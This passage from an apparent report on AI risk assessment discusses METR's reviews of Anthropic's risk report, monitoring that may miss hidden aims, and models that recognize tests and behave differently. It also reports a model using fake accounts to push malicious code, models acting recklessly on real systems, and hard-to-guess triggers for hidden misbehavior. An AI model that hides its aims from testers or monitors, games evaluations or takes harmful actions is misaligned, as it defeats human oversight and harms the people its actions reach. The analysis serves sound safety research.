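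The risk of such a failure can be estimated with something like an event tree, using judgments in place of most of the failure data. Suppose there is a 5% chance that tests have missed a serious misalignment and a 20% chance that monitoring would fail to stop the harm. If the two failures are independent, the risk is 1%. But as in other event trees, they may share a cause. A model that can hide its aims from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors, and the risk could then be close to 5%.

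METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, published a review of the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to align the models.

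The judgment about the July models relied more on confidence that exposure was limited than on confidence that failure was unlikely. That is reasonable for those models, but it gives little reassurance about more capable ones, even if developers align and monitor them equally well.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. If they are right, a favorable conclusion is weak evidence of low risk, because the methods would probably lead to the same conclusion even if the risk were higher.

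After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions.

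METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Such reviews are difficult because there are no agreed measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no established way to tell whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but she notes it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

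### Failures that depend on recognizing a test

The sampling methods above can estimate the rate of failures that happen by chance, provided that the tests represent real use or that testers can correct for the difference. Tests stop representing real use when a model recognizes them and behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 cases that it classifies as real use, and never in cases that it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests and all real use, testers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. Running more tests will make them more confident in this wrong estimate. If the model recognizes every test, they will see no failures during testing.

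Reweighting the tests with importance sampling can't correct this. The method works only if every situation in which the system could fail has some chance of appearing in the test, and here the dangerous situations are the ones the model does not recognize as tests. Extending a line through the highest scores has the same problem, since those scores also come from tests.

In the AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or more aware that they were being evaluated. They would behave well in the test in either case, so repeating it would not show which explanation is right. Anthropic's risk report also lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more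 common than the company believes.

A model may behave worse, rather than better, when it thinks it is being tested. In the four earlier incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and they acted recklessly on real systems. An evaluation can therefore overstate a danger as well as hide it, depending on how the model's behavior changes when it thinks nothing is at stake.

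Wu and Hilton suggest testing for hidden misbehavior on a range of inputs wide enough to include every input the model could meet in real use, even if most have a tiny probability. Researchers would then estimate the chance that the model does something catastrophic on such an input. They would need to define catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. In principle this removes the gap between tests and real use, but it requires estimating extremely small probabilities for complicated behavior. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens in small models. A model could also misbehave only after a signal as hard to guess as the input to a cryptographic hash. No search would find that signal, so testers would need a method that works from the model's internal activity. The one Wu and Hilton tried was less accurate than importance sampling, even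 on their simple problems.
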